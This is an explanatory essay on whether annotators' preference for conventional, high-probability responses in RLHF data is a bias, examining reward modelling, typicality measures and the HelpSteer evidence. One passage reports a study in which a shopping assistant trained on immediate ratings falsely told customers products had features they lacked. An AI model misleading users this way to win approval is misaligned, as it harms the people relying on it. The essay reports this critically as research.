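# Is Annotators' Preference for Conventional Responses a Bias or a Sign of Quality?

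## How preferences are collected and how conventionality is measured

Developers of AI assistants train their language models partly on human judgments. An annotator reads two responses to the same request and marks the better one, and the developer then adjusts the model to produce more responses of the kind annotators choose. Annotators tend to choose the more conventional response, meaning the one a language model can predict more easily. People disagree about how to interpret this tendency. Some think annotators give familiarity too much weight and so teach models to be uniform. Others think annotators are recognising quality, because the expected answer is usually clearer, more correct and closer to what people want. A middle view is that familiarity is a real sign of quality, but annotators overweight it.

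### From a pair of responses to a trained model

A base model has learned only to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. Post-training turns it into an assistant. The developer usually starts with example answers, which teach the model to reply to a request instead of just continuing it, and then collects preference pairs, each made up of two responses to one prompt and a record of which one a rater judged better. Nathan Lambert gives a simple example in *Lecture 2* of his course on post-training. The prompt asks for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. Response A, which the rater picks, gives the textbook answer that molecules in the air scatter the shorter, blue wavelengths of sunlight more than the longer ones (Rayleigh scattering). Response B is a vague remark about light and the atmosphere that ends in "basically just physics".

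Lambert's textbook chapter *Preference Data* explains that developers rely on comparisons because people can tell a good answer from a bad one far more easily than they can write a good one. Raters often answer on a graded scale. Some scales have five points with a tie in the middle, while Anthropic's early work used eight points and allowed no tie. For training, developers usually reduce the answer to a winner and a loser, so slight and strong preferences are recorded the same way. Winning also means only that the rater preferred that response to the other one, and both may be wrong.

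The developer next trains a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices. It takes in a prompt and a response and puts out a single score, r. The usual link between scores and choices is a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

The formula assumes that each response has a hidden strength, and that A's chance of winning is its strength divided by the sum of both strengths. Writing each strength as exp(r) lets the score r take any value, and dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by A's strength gives the expression above.

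If the reward model gives the Rayleigh answer a score of 2 and the vague answer a score of 1, the predicted chance that a rater picks the Rayleigh answer is 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 73%. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same result, since only the difference matters. The training penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the rater's actual choice. In this example, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater picked the Rayleigh answer and 1.31 if the rater picked the vague one. Lowering the penalty over many thousands of pairs makes the scores better at predicting raters' choices.

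In the last step, the language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimisation algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. The developer subtracts from each score a penalty that grows as the language model becomes less like its original version. Some methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the pairs.

This process preserves very little of the rater's reasoning. In *Lecture 8*, Lambert lists helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and taste among the things that a reward model combines into one number. If raters pick the Rayleigh answer because it is right, and also a little because it sounds like the textbooks they have read, the score rises for both reasons, and nobody can separate them from the score alone.

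### Typicality as a number

To measure how conventional a response is, researchers look at how probable it is under a base model. Typicality in this sense is the average log-probability per token:

typicality = (1/n) × [log P(token 1 | prompt) + log P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) + … + log P(token n | prompt, all earlier tokens)]

At each position, the base model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The researcher gives the model the prompt and the response, records the probability of each response token, and averages the logarithms of these probabilities. The average is measured in nats if the logarithms are natural. Because the logarithm of a probability below 1 is negative, an average closer to zero means a more typical response.

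A 30-token response whose log-probabilities add up to −42 nats has a typicality of −42/30, or −1.4 nats per token. Since exp(−1.4) is about 0.25, the response would get the same score if the model had given every token a one-in-four chance. A 30-token response with a total of −72 has a typicality of −2.4, which corresponds to a chance of about one in eleven per token. The total is divided by length because every extra token lowers it. A 60-token response with the same average of −1.4 would total −84 and seem far less probable only because it is longer.

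In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) attribute the sameness of trained models to raters' taste for familiar text, and compute per-token log-likelihoods under two base models. They say they used base models because training on massive collections of text makes a model's probabilities reflect what people commonly write. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) report the same quantity with the sign reversed, as average surprise. In their data, very short stories by one base model averaged 1.9 nats per token under another developer's base model.

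They also had to correct a problem with scoring short texts. The first few tokens of any text are improbable when nothing before them indicates the subject, and they count for more of the average in a short text. The seven-letter story "Silence" came out at 6.2 nats per token when they scored it alone. They fixed this by putting the writing prompt in front and averaging over the story's tokens only, as the formula above does. The choice of base model can also tilt the result if that model wrote one of the responses, because a model tends to give high probability to its own writing.

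Even with those precautions, the number only approximates what people experience as familiar. *Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty Judgments* (2026) reports only moderate correlations between how improbable a metaphor is under a model and how novel people judge it to be. Neither high nor low typicality is a measure of quality. Nik Khah and Bahreini cite earlier work in which human writing is not at the most probable end of a model's range, and text sampled to be improbable is often incoherent.

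### Common wording and common ideas

A response can be conventional because its wording is predictable or because its idea is one that many writers would choose. Typicality tracks one of these senses better than the other.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the difference with two coffee jokes. The common one is "Why did the coffee file a police report? Because it got mugged!" In their example, a trained assistant gives this joke in response to each of five separate requests for one about coffee. The rarer one is "Cold brew is just coffee that took a gap year to find itself." When they asked for five jokes with probabilities, it came last, at 7%.

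The mugging joke is conventional in both idea and wording. Retelling it as "A flat white limped into the constabulary to report that persons unknown had mugged it" keeps the common idea but makes the wording strange. The gap-year joke has an unusual idea in conventional wording. Few people would think of comparing cold brew to a school-leaver, but taking a gap year to find oneself is close to a stock phrase, and a base model can probably predict most of what comes after "gap year".

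A factual counterpart is the question of why the sky is blue. The standard answer is Rayleigh scattering. An unusual but correct answer is that the blue we see is the light missing from other people's sunsets. The air scatters blue light out of passing sunbeams and down to us, and the light that remains looks red to people further along its path. Both answers use the same physics, but the second has a rare angle and rare wording.

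In *Echoes in AI*, Xu, Jojic and colleagues (2025) found the same split between wording and ideas in fiction. They had GPT-4 write 100 continuations of a very short Kafka story in which a man asks a policeman the way to the station. The policeman tells him to take the second left in 50 continuations and the second right in 18, with varied phrasing. In Kafka's own ending, the policeman tells him to give it up and turns away, a very odd plot turn in very plain words. If no two of the 50 second-left endings had exactly the same text, a count of exact texts would find each one once in 100 continuations, just as often as an ending whose idea occurred only once.

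Because different wordings of the same answer share probability, a model can rank a wrong answer above a right one. In *Surface Form Competition*, Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) asked GPT-3 for the most populous nation in North America. It gave "USA" a higher probability than "Canada", but gave "U.S. of A." a lower one.

When a response is built around one idea, its typicality is mostly a measure of wording. Its log-probability is the log-probability of the idea plus the log-probability of the words given the idea. An idea that half of all writers would choose contributes −0.7 nats, and an idea that one in a hundred would choose contributes −4.6. The difference is 0.13 nats per token over a response of 30 tokens, and 0.013 over 300 tokens. By comparison, the pairs of stories in Nik Khah and Bahreini's experiment differed by 0.3 to 0.45 nats per token on average. A story involves many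 choices of idea, and each unusual choice lowers its log-probability further.

*The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) similarly separates variety of form (vocabulary and sentence patterns) from variety of content. The two can change in opposite directions. In programming tasks, *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) found that preference training reduced variety in vocabulary and syntax, but the models produced a wider range of meaningfully different valid programs overall than base models did, because more of their programs were valid. Among valid programs alone, those from preference-trained models generally duplicated each other in meaning more often than those from models trained only on example answers.

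### Why "bias" needs a criterion

In statistics, the bias of an estimator is its expected value minus the true value, as Hahn and Harris explain in *What Does It Mean to be Biased* (2014). This bias can't be calculated without a true value. They add that a biased estimator isn't necessarily bad, since one with a small bias and little scatter can be closer to the truth, on average, than an unbiased one that varies widely.

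The philosopher Thomas Kelly defends a broader account along the same lines, in which bias is a systematic departure from a norm or a standard of correctness. The reviewer of his book *Bias* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that this is too broad. Someone who makes the same slip in every long division systematically departs from a standard, but we would call that a mistake rather than a bias. Kelly's narrower notion of symmetry, treating like cases alike, seems to fit ratings better. On this notion, a rater is biased toward typical text if she regularly prefers the more typical of two equally good responses. This leaves open which independent standard determines that two responses are equally good, and there are at least three candidates.

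Correctness, or success at the task, is the easiest criterion to check. An explanation of the sky, for example, can be checked against physics. Zhang and colleagues used this criterion when they compared responses with equal correctness ratings. But as Lambert points out, developers turn to preferences largely where there is no right answer. There is no correct joke about coffee, for instance. If correctness were the only criterion, any credit that raters give for clarity would also count as bias.

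One could instead ask what the rater would choose with time to think and check. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) observe that the usual pipeline assumes each rater has a preference and that the task captures it. They argue that raters often construct a preference on the spot from whatever is salient, and that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater and emotionally supportive to another. A preference is more likely to be the rater's own if it stays the same on another day and under another phrasing. They grant that many choices between a clearly better and a clearly worse response would stay the same under these changes.

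There is a little direct evidence that second judgments differ from first ones. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) had eight people rate their own chatbot conversations right away and again after a related later event, such as a booking confirmation. Over two weeks, they collected second ratings for 71 conversations. Trust changed (p = 0.045), mostly downward, and participants attributed this more to checking the answers and revisiting their options than to the passage of time. With eight participants, this is weak evidence at most, and the second ratings reflected new information as well as reconsideration.

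The remaining candidate is what users want over repeated use. Xu and colleagues describe how a plot element can seem inventive in the first output but mechanical after ten more. A rater who sees only one pair cannot notice this, no matter how long she thinks about it.

These standards can give very different results. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a shopping assistant on the immediate ratings of simulated customers. They scored the customer's true utility as −1 for a purchase that failed the customer's requirement, 0 for no purchase, and up to 1 for a suitable one, depending on price. Satisfaction rose during training while true utility fell below zero. In one example, the assistant claimed that two products had the 8K resolution the customer needed, when neither did. The ratings were a fair record of customers' satisfaction in the moment but a poor guide to whether they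 had made a good purchase. Ratings that favor familiar responses can have the same problem, though familiarity was not what misled these customers.

Suppose a rater prefers the mugging joke to the gap-year joke. Correctness can't determine whether she chose well. If she still finds it funnier the next day, her choice is valid by the standard of reflection. But a model trained on many such choices will keep telling the same joke to a user who asks for a coffee joke every morning, so by the standard of repeated use, raters overvalued that joke. In the sky pair, a rater who prefers the Rayleigh answer to the one about sunsets may well stand by her choice on reflection, because the answer names the mechanism and gives the reader a term to look up. Someone who asks the question once also loses nothing by getting the usual answer. Yet both explanations are correct, so if correctness is the only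 criterion, a regular preference for the standard one is a bias.

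## The case that raters overweight familiarity

Zhang and colleagues judge raters by the standard of correctness and conclude that raters give familiar text more credit than it deserves. Their paper came out in October 2025 and was presented at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. Earlier researchers had mostly blamed training methods for the sameness of trained models. Some pointed to reward models that combine many people's tastes into one score, others to an optimisation step that amplifies majority choices. Zhang and colleagues think the problem starts earlier, in the ratings. If raters give familiar text extra credit, a reward model that predicts their choices perfectly will do the same, and even a perfect optimisation algorithm will then favour familiar text.

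Collecting more ratings wouldn't help either, because a larger sample averages out random errors but not errors that all lean the same way. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) makes this argument and counts typicality bias among the effects that persist however much preference data a developer gathers.

In a blog post about the work, Zhang, Yu and colleagues write that annotators prefer conventional text over "equally valid but less typical alternatives". The argument depends on the alternatives being equally valid, and most of the dispute is about whether the responses Zhang and colleagues compared were equally good.

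### From psychology to a formula

Several findings in psychology give reason to expect that raters will favor familiar text. People tend to like things more after encountering them (the mere-exposure effect) and to think things more likely when they come to mind easily (the availability heuristic). Text that is easy to process strikes readers as truer and better, and readers accept information less critically when it fits what they already have in mind. The research that Zhang and colleagues cite for these effects runs from the 1960s to 2014, before anyone was paid to rate chatbot responses, and it doesn't estimate how strongly raters favor familiar text.

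To get an estimate, Zhang and colleagues write the reward as a sum:

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α × log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

Here x is the prompt and y the response. r_true, called true task utility, is how well the response does what the task requires. The next term is the log-probability of the response under a base model, multiplied by the typicality weight α. The last term, ε, is noise. If α is zero, raters give no credit for typicality itself. If α is positive, the more typical of two equally useful responses gets the higher reward.

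The noise term depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for both responses and drops out of a comparison:

rA − rB = [r_true(A) − r_true(B)] + α × [log π_ref(A) − log π_ref(B)]

The Bradley–Terry formula converts this difference into a probability of winning. If the mugging joke and the gap-year joke are equally funny, the first bracket is zero and the difference depends only on typicality. With a positive α, the joke that is more probable under the base model then wins more than half the time. Zhang and colleagues derive mode collapse from a positive α, but their conclusion is only as strong as the evidence that α is positive.

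### The test on HelpSteer

Estimating α requires a dataset with both a score for true utility and an overall verdict. Zhang and colleagues used *HelpSteer*, which Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) built at the chip company Nvidia. Wang and colleagues collected 10,459 prompts and had an Nvidia model write four responses to each. About 200 contractors in the United States then scored the responses from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. After quality checks, 37,120 scored responses remained.

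The contractors scored each response on its own. Zhang and colleagues later paired responses to the same prompt and counted the one with the higher helpfulness score as the winner. They assumed that correctness was the true utility, which makes the first bracket zero in the 6,874 pairs where both responses had the same correctness score.

Each response's typicality was measured under two base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5, neither of which had written any of the responses. A logistic regression estimated how a response's odds of winning change with the gap in typicality between the two responses in a pair. The regression was also run on all 28,283 pairs, with the difference in correctness as a second predictor.

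| Pairs | Base model | α | Odds ratio per standard deviation | Rise in win probability, from one standard deviation below the mean to one above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal correctness (6,874) | Llama 3.1 405B | 0.57 | 1.42 | 17 points |
| Equal correctness (6,874) | GLM 4.5 | 0.65 | 1.47 | 19 points |
| All, adjusted for correctness (28,283) | Llama 3.1 405B | 0.46 | 1.80 | 28 points |
| All, adjusted for correctness (28,283) | GLM 4.5 | 0.49 | 1.83 | 29 points |

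An α of 0.57 means that an advantage of one nat per token in typicality multiplies a response's odds of winning by exp(0.57), or about 1.77. If two equally correct responses have typicalities of −1.4 and −2.4, the more typical one should win about 64% of the time.

Most pairs were closer than that. The odds ratio per standard deviation is exp(α × standard deviation), so the standard deviation is the logarithm of the odds ratio divided by α. For Llama, this is ln(1.42) / 0.57, or about 0.62 nats per token. A response that is less typical than its rival by this amount wins about 41% of the time, compared with about 59% for one that is more typical by the same amount. This is the 17-point difference in the table.

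Chance is not a plausible explanation, since the standard errors for the equal-correctness pairs are about 0.07 and the p-values are below 10⁻¹⁴. Two base models from different developers also gave similar results. But the effect is modest. If the gaps in typicality follow a bell curve, the more typical response wins about 57% of the equal-correctness pairs. The Decoder's *Verbalized sampling is a simple prompt technique meant to make AI responses less boring*, a news report on the paper, greatly overstates the effect when it reports that human raters "almost always" picked the answers that the base models ranked as most likely.

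Across all pairs, α falls while the odds ratio rises. Zhang and colleagues call these effects slightly smaller, which is true per nat but not per standard deviation. The same backwards calculation gives a standard deviation of about 1.29 nats for Llama, roughly twice as large as before, so the odds ratio rises even though each nat has a slightly smaller effect. The spread is probably wider because this larger set includes pairs in which one response was right and the other had gone badly wrong. A response that drifts off the subject or breaks down halfway is usually improbable as well as incorrect.

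The formula also uses the log-probability of the whole response, while the regression used the average per token. HelpSteer responses average about 500 characters, or about 110 tokens, so an α of 0.57 for the average corresponds to about 0.005 for the total. This conversion doesn't change the sign of α, but it means 0.57 is much too large to put into the formula.

### Four more datasets

Zhang and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in four well-known preference datasets. They drew 2,500 pairs from each and counted how often the preferred response was the more typical one, using five smaller base models to measure typicality. OpenAI's TL;DR dataset contains people's judgments of summaries. UltraFeedback has labels from GPT-4, HelpSteer2 has human ratings, and Skywork Preference has a mixture of sources.

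Across the twenty combinations of dataset and base model, the preferred response was the more typical one in 51.6% to 61.7% of pairs. Zhang and colleagues write that the rate is consistently 4 to 12 percentage points above the 50% expected by chance, but two bars in their chart are only 1.6 and 2.4 points above it. With 2,500 pairs, the margin of error is about 2 points either way, so the lowest result is compatible with no preference.

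The low values come from TL;DR, the summary dataset, where the rate ranges from 51.6% to 56.4% depending on the base model, compared with 56.2% to 61.7% for the other three datasets. This fits the hypothesis poorly, because TL;DR is the only one of the four that consists purely of people choosing between responses side by side. Summaries of the same post may be too alike in wording for typicality to matter much.

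UltraFeedback doesn't provide direct evidence about human raters, because GPT-4 chose the winners. The preferred response was the more typical one in 57.5% to 60.2% of pairs, a higher rate than for the human judgments of summaries. GPT-4 may have learned to prefer typical text from human ratings during its post-training, in which case the result is indirect evidence about people. But a language model could also favor predictable text for reasons unrelated to human psychology, or the typical responses could have been better. Since a similar rate appears without human raters, the rate alone is poor evidence that the mere-exposure effect or ease of reading influences people's ratings. The same caution applies to whatever part of Skywork Preference came from models.

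This second test also has no control for quality. Zhang and colleagues explain that they couldn't repeat the regression because most of the four datasets have no separate labels for correctness and helpfulness. HelpSteer2 does have them. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) reports that at least three people scored each response on the same five attributes as in the original dataset, and that the correlation between correctness and helpfulness was 0.94. The more helpful response in HelpSteer2 is therefore nearly always the more correct one. It is also the more typical one in 56% to 61% of pairs, and much of that must be because correct responses tend to be typical. That is a reason to think typicality is a sign of quality, but it leaves open whether raters overweight it.

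In a version of the paper submitted to ICLR 2026, another machine-learning conference, Zhang and colleagues describe the same twenty percentages the opposite way, as the rate at which base models agree with the preferred choice. They conclude that base models "exhibit implicit preference toward human preference", meaning that a base model already has some idea of which responses people will like. Both descriptions fit because the percentage only measures how often two rankings agree. It can't show whether people prefer familiar text because it is familiar or because it has more of what they want.

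### Whether equal correctness means equal quality

The HelpSteer regression is therefore the main evidence, and it depends on the assumption that two equally correct responses are equally good. The contractors' instructions, which Wang and colleagues reproduce in full, define a correct response as one that makes no factual mistakes and covers everything the prompt asked for. This strengthens Zhang and colleagues' case, because matching on correctness removes differences in completeness as well as in accuracy.

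Two responses with the same correctness score can still differ in quality. A contractor could easily mark one of them down for being muddled without being biased. The instructions define coherence as being clear, consistent and easy to follow, without repetition. Complexity ranges from language a child could understand to an expert's vocabulary, and verbosity is wordiness relative to what the prompt calls for. Across the dataset, helpfulness has a correlation of 0.85 with correctness, 0.63 with coherence, 0.26 with verbosity and 0.24 with complexity.

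The way the pairs were selected adds to this concern. The regression requires a winner in each pair, so pairs with equal helpfulness scores were presumably dropped. If so, each of the 6,874 pairs contains two responses that a contractor rated equally correct but not equally helpful. Something other than the correctness score must explain the difference in helpfulness, and typicality is the only candidate included in the regression.

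Statisticians call the resulting error omitted-variable bias. Suppose that raters care nothing for typicality, so the true α is zero, and that among equally correct responses they go by coherence alone. Each extra point of coherence adds 1.0 to the log-odds of winning. Suppose also that clearer responses tend to be more predictable, so that coherence rises by 0.57 points for every nat of typicality:

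log-odds that A wins = 0 × (typicality gap) + 1.0 × (coherence gap)

coherence gap = 0.57 × (typicality gap) + differences unrelated to typicality

Suppose a researcher runs the regression without the coherence scores. Response A is one nat more typical than response B, so on average it is 0.57 points more coherent. Its log-odds of winning are 1.0 × 0.57 = 0.57, so it wins about 64% of the time. From that win rate, the researcher reports an α of about 0.57. (The estimate would be slightly lower, because the part of coherence that is unrelated to typicality acts as extra noise.) A large sample and a tiny p-value don't rule out this mistake, because typicality really is associated with winning.

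In general, the estimated α is roughly the true α plus the weight on coherence times the rise in coherence per nat. If the weight on coherence were 0.5 instead of 1.0, coherence would account for about 0.29 of the 0.57, leaving 0.28 as bias. So the HelpSteer result is compatible with a bias of the size Zhang and colleagues report, half that size, or none, depending on the weight on coherence and the rise in coherence per nat, neither of which they estimated.

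HelpSteer's own statistics give some idea of those numbers and support Zhang and colleagues. The square of a correlation is the share of variation that one measure explains in another, so correctness alone explains 72.7% of the variation in helpfulness. Wang and colleagues report that all four attributes together explain 73.0%. Coherence, complexity and verbosity thus add 0.3 points, or about 1% of what correctness leaves unexplained. Typicality seems to explain more, since by a standard approximation its odds ratio of 1.42 per standard deviation corresponds to about 4% of the variation on the log-odds scale. If typicality were only a proxy for coherence, it could not predict the winner better than coherence itself. The comparison is rough because one figure comes from all the responses and the other from selected pairs, but it suggests that a weight of 1.0 is too high and that coherence,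 as the contractors scored it, probably explains only part of α.

The coherence scores may be unreliable. Only one person scored each response in HelpSteer, so agreement between contractors can't be measured. HelpSteer2 began with largely the same instructions, and Wang and colleagues report that its raters' initial agreement was 0.47 for correctness and only 0.17 for coherence, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Scores this inconsistent can't capture much of the clarity that readers notice. Actual coherence could therefore affect helpfulness a good deal more than the scores suggest, and adding them to the regression would remove only some of the problem.

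Noise in the correctness scores matters less than one might expect. The same contractor scored a response for both correctness and helpfulness, so one who wrongly believed it was accurate would have raised both scores. Matching on correctness accounts for these mistakes, but not for the coarseness of the five-point scale. Two responses may both score 3, which means mostly accurate with a small amount of missing information, even though one is missing more than the other.

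### What typicality measures in this dataset

The objection also depends on coherent responses being more typical than incoherent ones, and Wang and colleagues, who made HelpSteer, assumed that they are. To measure coherence automatically for a model they had trained on the data, they used the perplexity of its responses under a base model, taking lower perplexity to mean more coherent text. Perplexity is exp(−typicality), so their measure of coherence is, apart from a change of scale, the same quantity that Zhang and colleagues treat as familiarity.

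Wang and colleagues had some grounds for this. Their base model could tell original documents from shuffled versions of them with 98.5% accuracy on Reddit posts and 99.7% on legal texts. But shuffling damages a text drastically, and HelpSteer responses already averaged 3.3 out of 4 for coherence. A measure that detects shuffled documents may not help much in telling a fairly clear answer from a very clear one.

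The link does not hold in every setting. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) found no correlation between perplexity and judged fluency in text from models that researchers had pushed toward a chosen concept or style. By contrast, a simple measure of vocabulary variety had a correlation of 0.81 with judged fluency. One reason is that a model stuck repeating a phrase produces text that is easy to predict but tiresome to read. HelpSteer's instructions count repetition as a fault in coherence, so a repetitive response would be both typical and incoherent. If the data contained many such responses, leaving out coherence would have made α too low instead of too high.

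Complexity could also lead the regression to understate raters' preference for familiar wording. More complex responses scored slightly higher for helpfulness, and expert vocabulary is probably harder for a base model to predict than plain words, so raters may have rewarded expertise in spite of its unfamiliar wording. Length probably leads the regression to overstate the preference. *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection* (2026) found that average log-probability rises with response length, and longer responses in HelpSteer also scored slightly higher for helpfulness.

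The dataset's prompts pose a further difficulty, because many of them include a passage of text and ask for a summary, a rewrite or an answer drawn from it. The average prompt is about 2,500 characters long, five times the length of the average response. A base model assigns higher probability to words that have just appeared in the prompt, so for these tasks a response's typicality partly reflects how closely it follows the passage. Someone who wants a contract summarised has good reason to prefer a summary that keeps to the contract's own terms, and that preference has little to do with a taste for familiar writing.

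Responses that stay close to the source don't always score well. A worked example in the contractors' instructions asks for a two-sentence summary of a passage about blue light from screens. A response that copies the passage's first sentence gets 4 for coherence, 1 for correctness and 0 for helpfulness, although a base model could easily predict almost every word of it. Matching responses on correctness prevents a copied sentence like this from being paired with a proper summary, but one summary in a pair of acceptable ones may still be closer to the source.

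Zhang and colleagues worry most about tasks with many equally good answers, such as jokes and stories, where they expect typicality to decide the outcome. HelpSteer tests this only indirectly, because it consists mainly of documents and questions, and summaries and extracts have a narrower range of good answers. Raters might favor familiarity more strongly in creative work, because they have less else to go on, or less strongly, because they are looking for something fresh. The α estimated from HelpSteer doesn't show which.

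Neither the October 2025 preprint nor the ICLR version includes coherence, complexity or verbosity in the regression, and nobody seems to have published a reanalysis that does. HelpSteer is public and already contains these scores, so the first step would be to add them as predictors. HelpSteer2 would allow a better test. It has 10,681 prompts with two responses each, and most of the prompts come from conversations that ChatGPT users chose to share, which are closer to what people ask an assistant than Nvidia's document tasks are. After clearer instructions and the removal of about half of all annotations, agreement on correctness rose to 0.79, but agreement on coherence reached only 0.43, so some doubt about clarity would remain. A researcher would also have to control for who wrote each response, because the responses come from several models and, in about 6% of cases, from people. If α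 stayed near 0.57 in HelpSteer2 with both correctness and coherence in the regression, it would be much harder to explain the preference for typical text as a preference for clear and accurate text.

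## The case that the expected answer is usually better

Someone who defends raters can grant that they favour typical text and argue that typical responses are better often enough to make this a sensible habit. Correct answers tend to agree with one another. Strange text often has something wrong with it, and readers find familiar forms easier to use. The argument is weaker when many people believe the same falsehood.

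### Correct answers agree with one another

Suppose many people attempt a question that has one right answer. If 40% choose it and 10% choose each of six wrong answers, most people are wrong, but the right answer is still four times as common as any other. Because there are many ways to be wrong, mistakes rarely concentrate on one answer. A person who knew nothing about the subject could therefore do well by picking the most common answer.

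A rater comparing two of these attempts can use the same shortcut. Exactly one attempt is right in 48 of every 100 random pairs, and in all 48 the right answer is also the more common one. A rater who always chose the more expected answer would therefore never choose a mistake over a correct answer.

Engineers already rely on this reasoning. In 2022, Xuezhi Wang and colleagues introduced self-consistency, a method in which a language model answers the same question many times and the most frequent final answer wins. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) gives a lower bound on how reliably such a vote finds the commonest answer:

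P(vote returns the commonest answer) ≥ 1 − (m − 1) × exp(−Kγ²/2)

K is the number of independent attempts, m is the number of possible answers, and γ is the most common answer's lead over the runner-up. In the example, m is 7 and γ is 0.3. A single attempt is right 40% of the time. With 100 attempts, the vote is right at least 93% of the time, and the real figure is higher because the bound is loose.

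The most common answer is usually right on hard mathematics too. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) had three open-weight models answer 150 competition questions 16 times each. The most frequent answer was right in 78.4% of cases, and at least one of the 16 answers was right in 87.7%. So when a model found the right answer at least once, that answer was also its most frequent about 89% of the time.

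The argument also requires errors to be spread across different wrong answers. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measured this in two sizes of Qwen3, an open-weight model that can answer directly or write out its reasoning first. He calculated how often two wrong answers to the same problem were identical. In the example above, with six equally common wrong answers, the rate would be one in six, or 17%.

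| Benchmark | Answer format | Wrong answers that match, reasoning off | Wrong answers that match, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition maths) | Open | 10–14% | 19–26% |
| AMC (competition maths) | Open | 16–22% | 25–59% |
| MATH-500 (maths) | Open | 30–38% | 49–51% |
| MMLU-Pro (mixed subjects) | Ten options | 59–60% | 75–77% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Four options | 61–65% | 74–77% |

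The AIME results are fairly close to the example, as are the AMC results with reasoning off. Wrong answers match each other much more often on MATH-500 and the two multiple-choice benchmarks. On the multiple-choice benchmarks, the small number of options explains only part of this. If a model were equally likely to pick each wrong option, two wrong answers would match 33% of the time on GPQA-Diamond, which has three wrong options, and 11% of the time on MMLU-Pro, which has nine.

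Voting can still work when errors cluster on the same wrong answer, as long as the right answer is more common. Across eight models, Althoubi found that replacing a single attempt with a vote among eight attempts removed about a quarter of the errors on MATH-500 and between 9% and 16% on the other benchmarks. The most common answer is therefore somewhat more likely to be right than a random attempt, though the improvement is much smaller than in the example.

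A base model learns from what people write, so it should find an answer easier to predict if many people have given it. But going from common answers to typical responses takes a further step, because these votes count only final answers, whereas the typicality of a long response depends mostly on its wording. The link between probability and correctness can even reverse. In the smaller Qwen3 model, Althoubi found that answers with a higher log-probability were more likely to be right when reasoning was off, but more likely to be wrong when it was on.

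### Strange text often contains a mistake

An unexpected word may be a fresh choice or a mistake, and in computer code we can check which. In *On the "Naturalness" of Buggy Code*, Ray, Hellendoorn and colleagues (2015) studied 8,296 bug fixes from ten Java projects. They treated the lines deleted in each fix as buggy and their replacements as fixed. They then measured how improbable each line was under a simple language model trained on the rest of the project. This measure is typicality with the sign reversed, in bits instead of nats.

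For fixes that deleted at most five lines, buggy lines were about 1.4 bits per token more surprising than lines with no known bug, and surprise fell by about 1.2 bits (about 0.85 nats) after the fix. That drop is larger than the typical gap of 0.62 nats between equally correct HelpSteer responses.

One of their examples comes from Netty, a library for network programs. A programmer had called the method setSuccess instead of the correct one, trySuccess. The same file had already used trySuccess three times and had never used setSuccess in a similar place. The wrong line was less predictable to the language model, at 5.96 bits per token, than the corrected line, at 1.34. The model could detect that the wrong line broke a pattern without understanding what either method did, and in this case following the pattern was correct.

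Surprise is still a fairly weak signal. The effect size for these fixes was 0.47, so if both sets of scores follow bell curves, a random buggy line is more surprising than a random clean one about 63% of the time. When Ray and colleagues used surprise to choose which 5% of lines a programmer should inspect first, it did only 17% better than a random order. After they adjusted for the type of line and how often that type had contained bugs before, it did more than twice as well as random.

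Some bugs look ordinary. In another example, a programmer copied a line that used the variable maxChunkSize and forgot to change the name to maxHeaderSize. The project already contained the copied line, so the bug was easy to predict, and correcting it made the line 5.75 bits more surprising. Conversely, a harmless new line for logging messages was surprising only because nothing like it had appeared before.

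The evidence is more mixed for code that language models write. *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans* (2026) cites a study in which generated code was less likely to work when the model's uncertainty was higher during generation. *AlignCoder* (2026) describes the correlation between predictable code and correct code as moderate, and notes that code in an uncommon style can be correct. In *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025), models completed lines at places where programmers had once made mistakes. On average, they produced correct and buggy lines about equally often, at a ratio of 1.01 to 1.

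Devanbu, who worked on the 2015 study, later ran a test in which choosing the most predictable program was often worse than guessing. In *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, Ribeiro and Devanbu (2025) gave four models sets of four programs for the same task, only one of them correct. From each set, the researchers picked the program with the highest average log-probability per token, the same calculation used for typicality. On BigCodeBench, a set of realistic programming tasks, this method found the correct program only 5–6% of the time, compared with about 27% for random choice. On the easier HumanEval tasks, it succeeded 21–37% of the time, compared with about 31% for random choice.

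Much of this failure probably comes from how they built the test. The correct programs were the benchmarks' reference solutions, and the incorrect ones were failed attempts by other language models. Models tend to give high probability to text in a model's style, so the choice was partly between two kinds of author. On BigCodeBench they also kept only tasks that three well-known models had all failed, which favours mistakes that models tend to make. The result is poor evidence that typical code is worse in general, but it does show that predictability can strongly favour the wrong answer when the mistakes are plausible.

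Strangeness seems to be a better sign of a slip than of a misunderstanding. A slip departs from a pattern the writer knows, so it tends to look odd, while a misunderstanding can produce fluent, standard text that is wrong. If one response in a preference pair has garbled sentences or wanders off the subject, a rater has good reason to distrust it for being strange. Strangeness is a much less useful guide when two polished responses disagree about a fact.

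### Readers benefit from conventions

Typicality can be a clue to something else, such as accuracy, but it can also make a response better directly. The philosopher David Lewis explained why in *Convention* (1969). He described a convention as a regular way of solving a coordination problem. People follow it because they expect others to, and each prefers to follow it as long as the others do. Another way would have worked just as well if everyone had adopted it.

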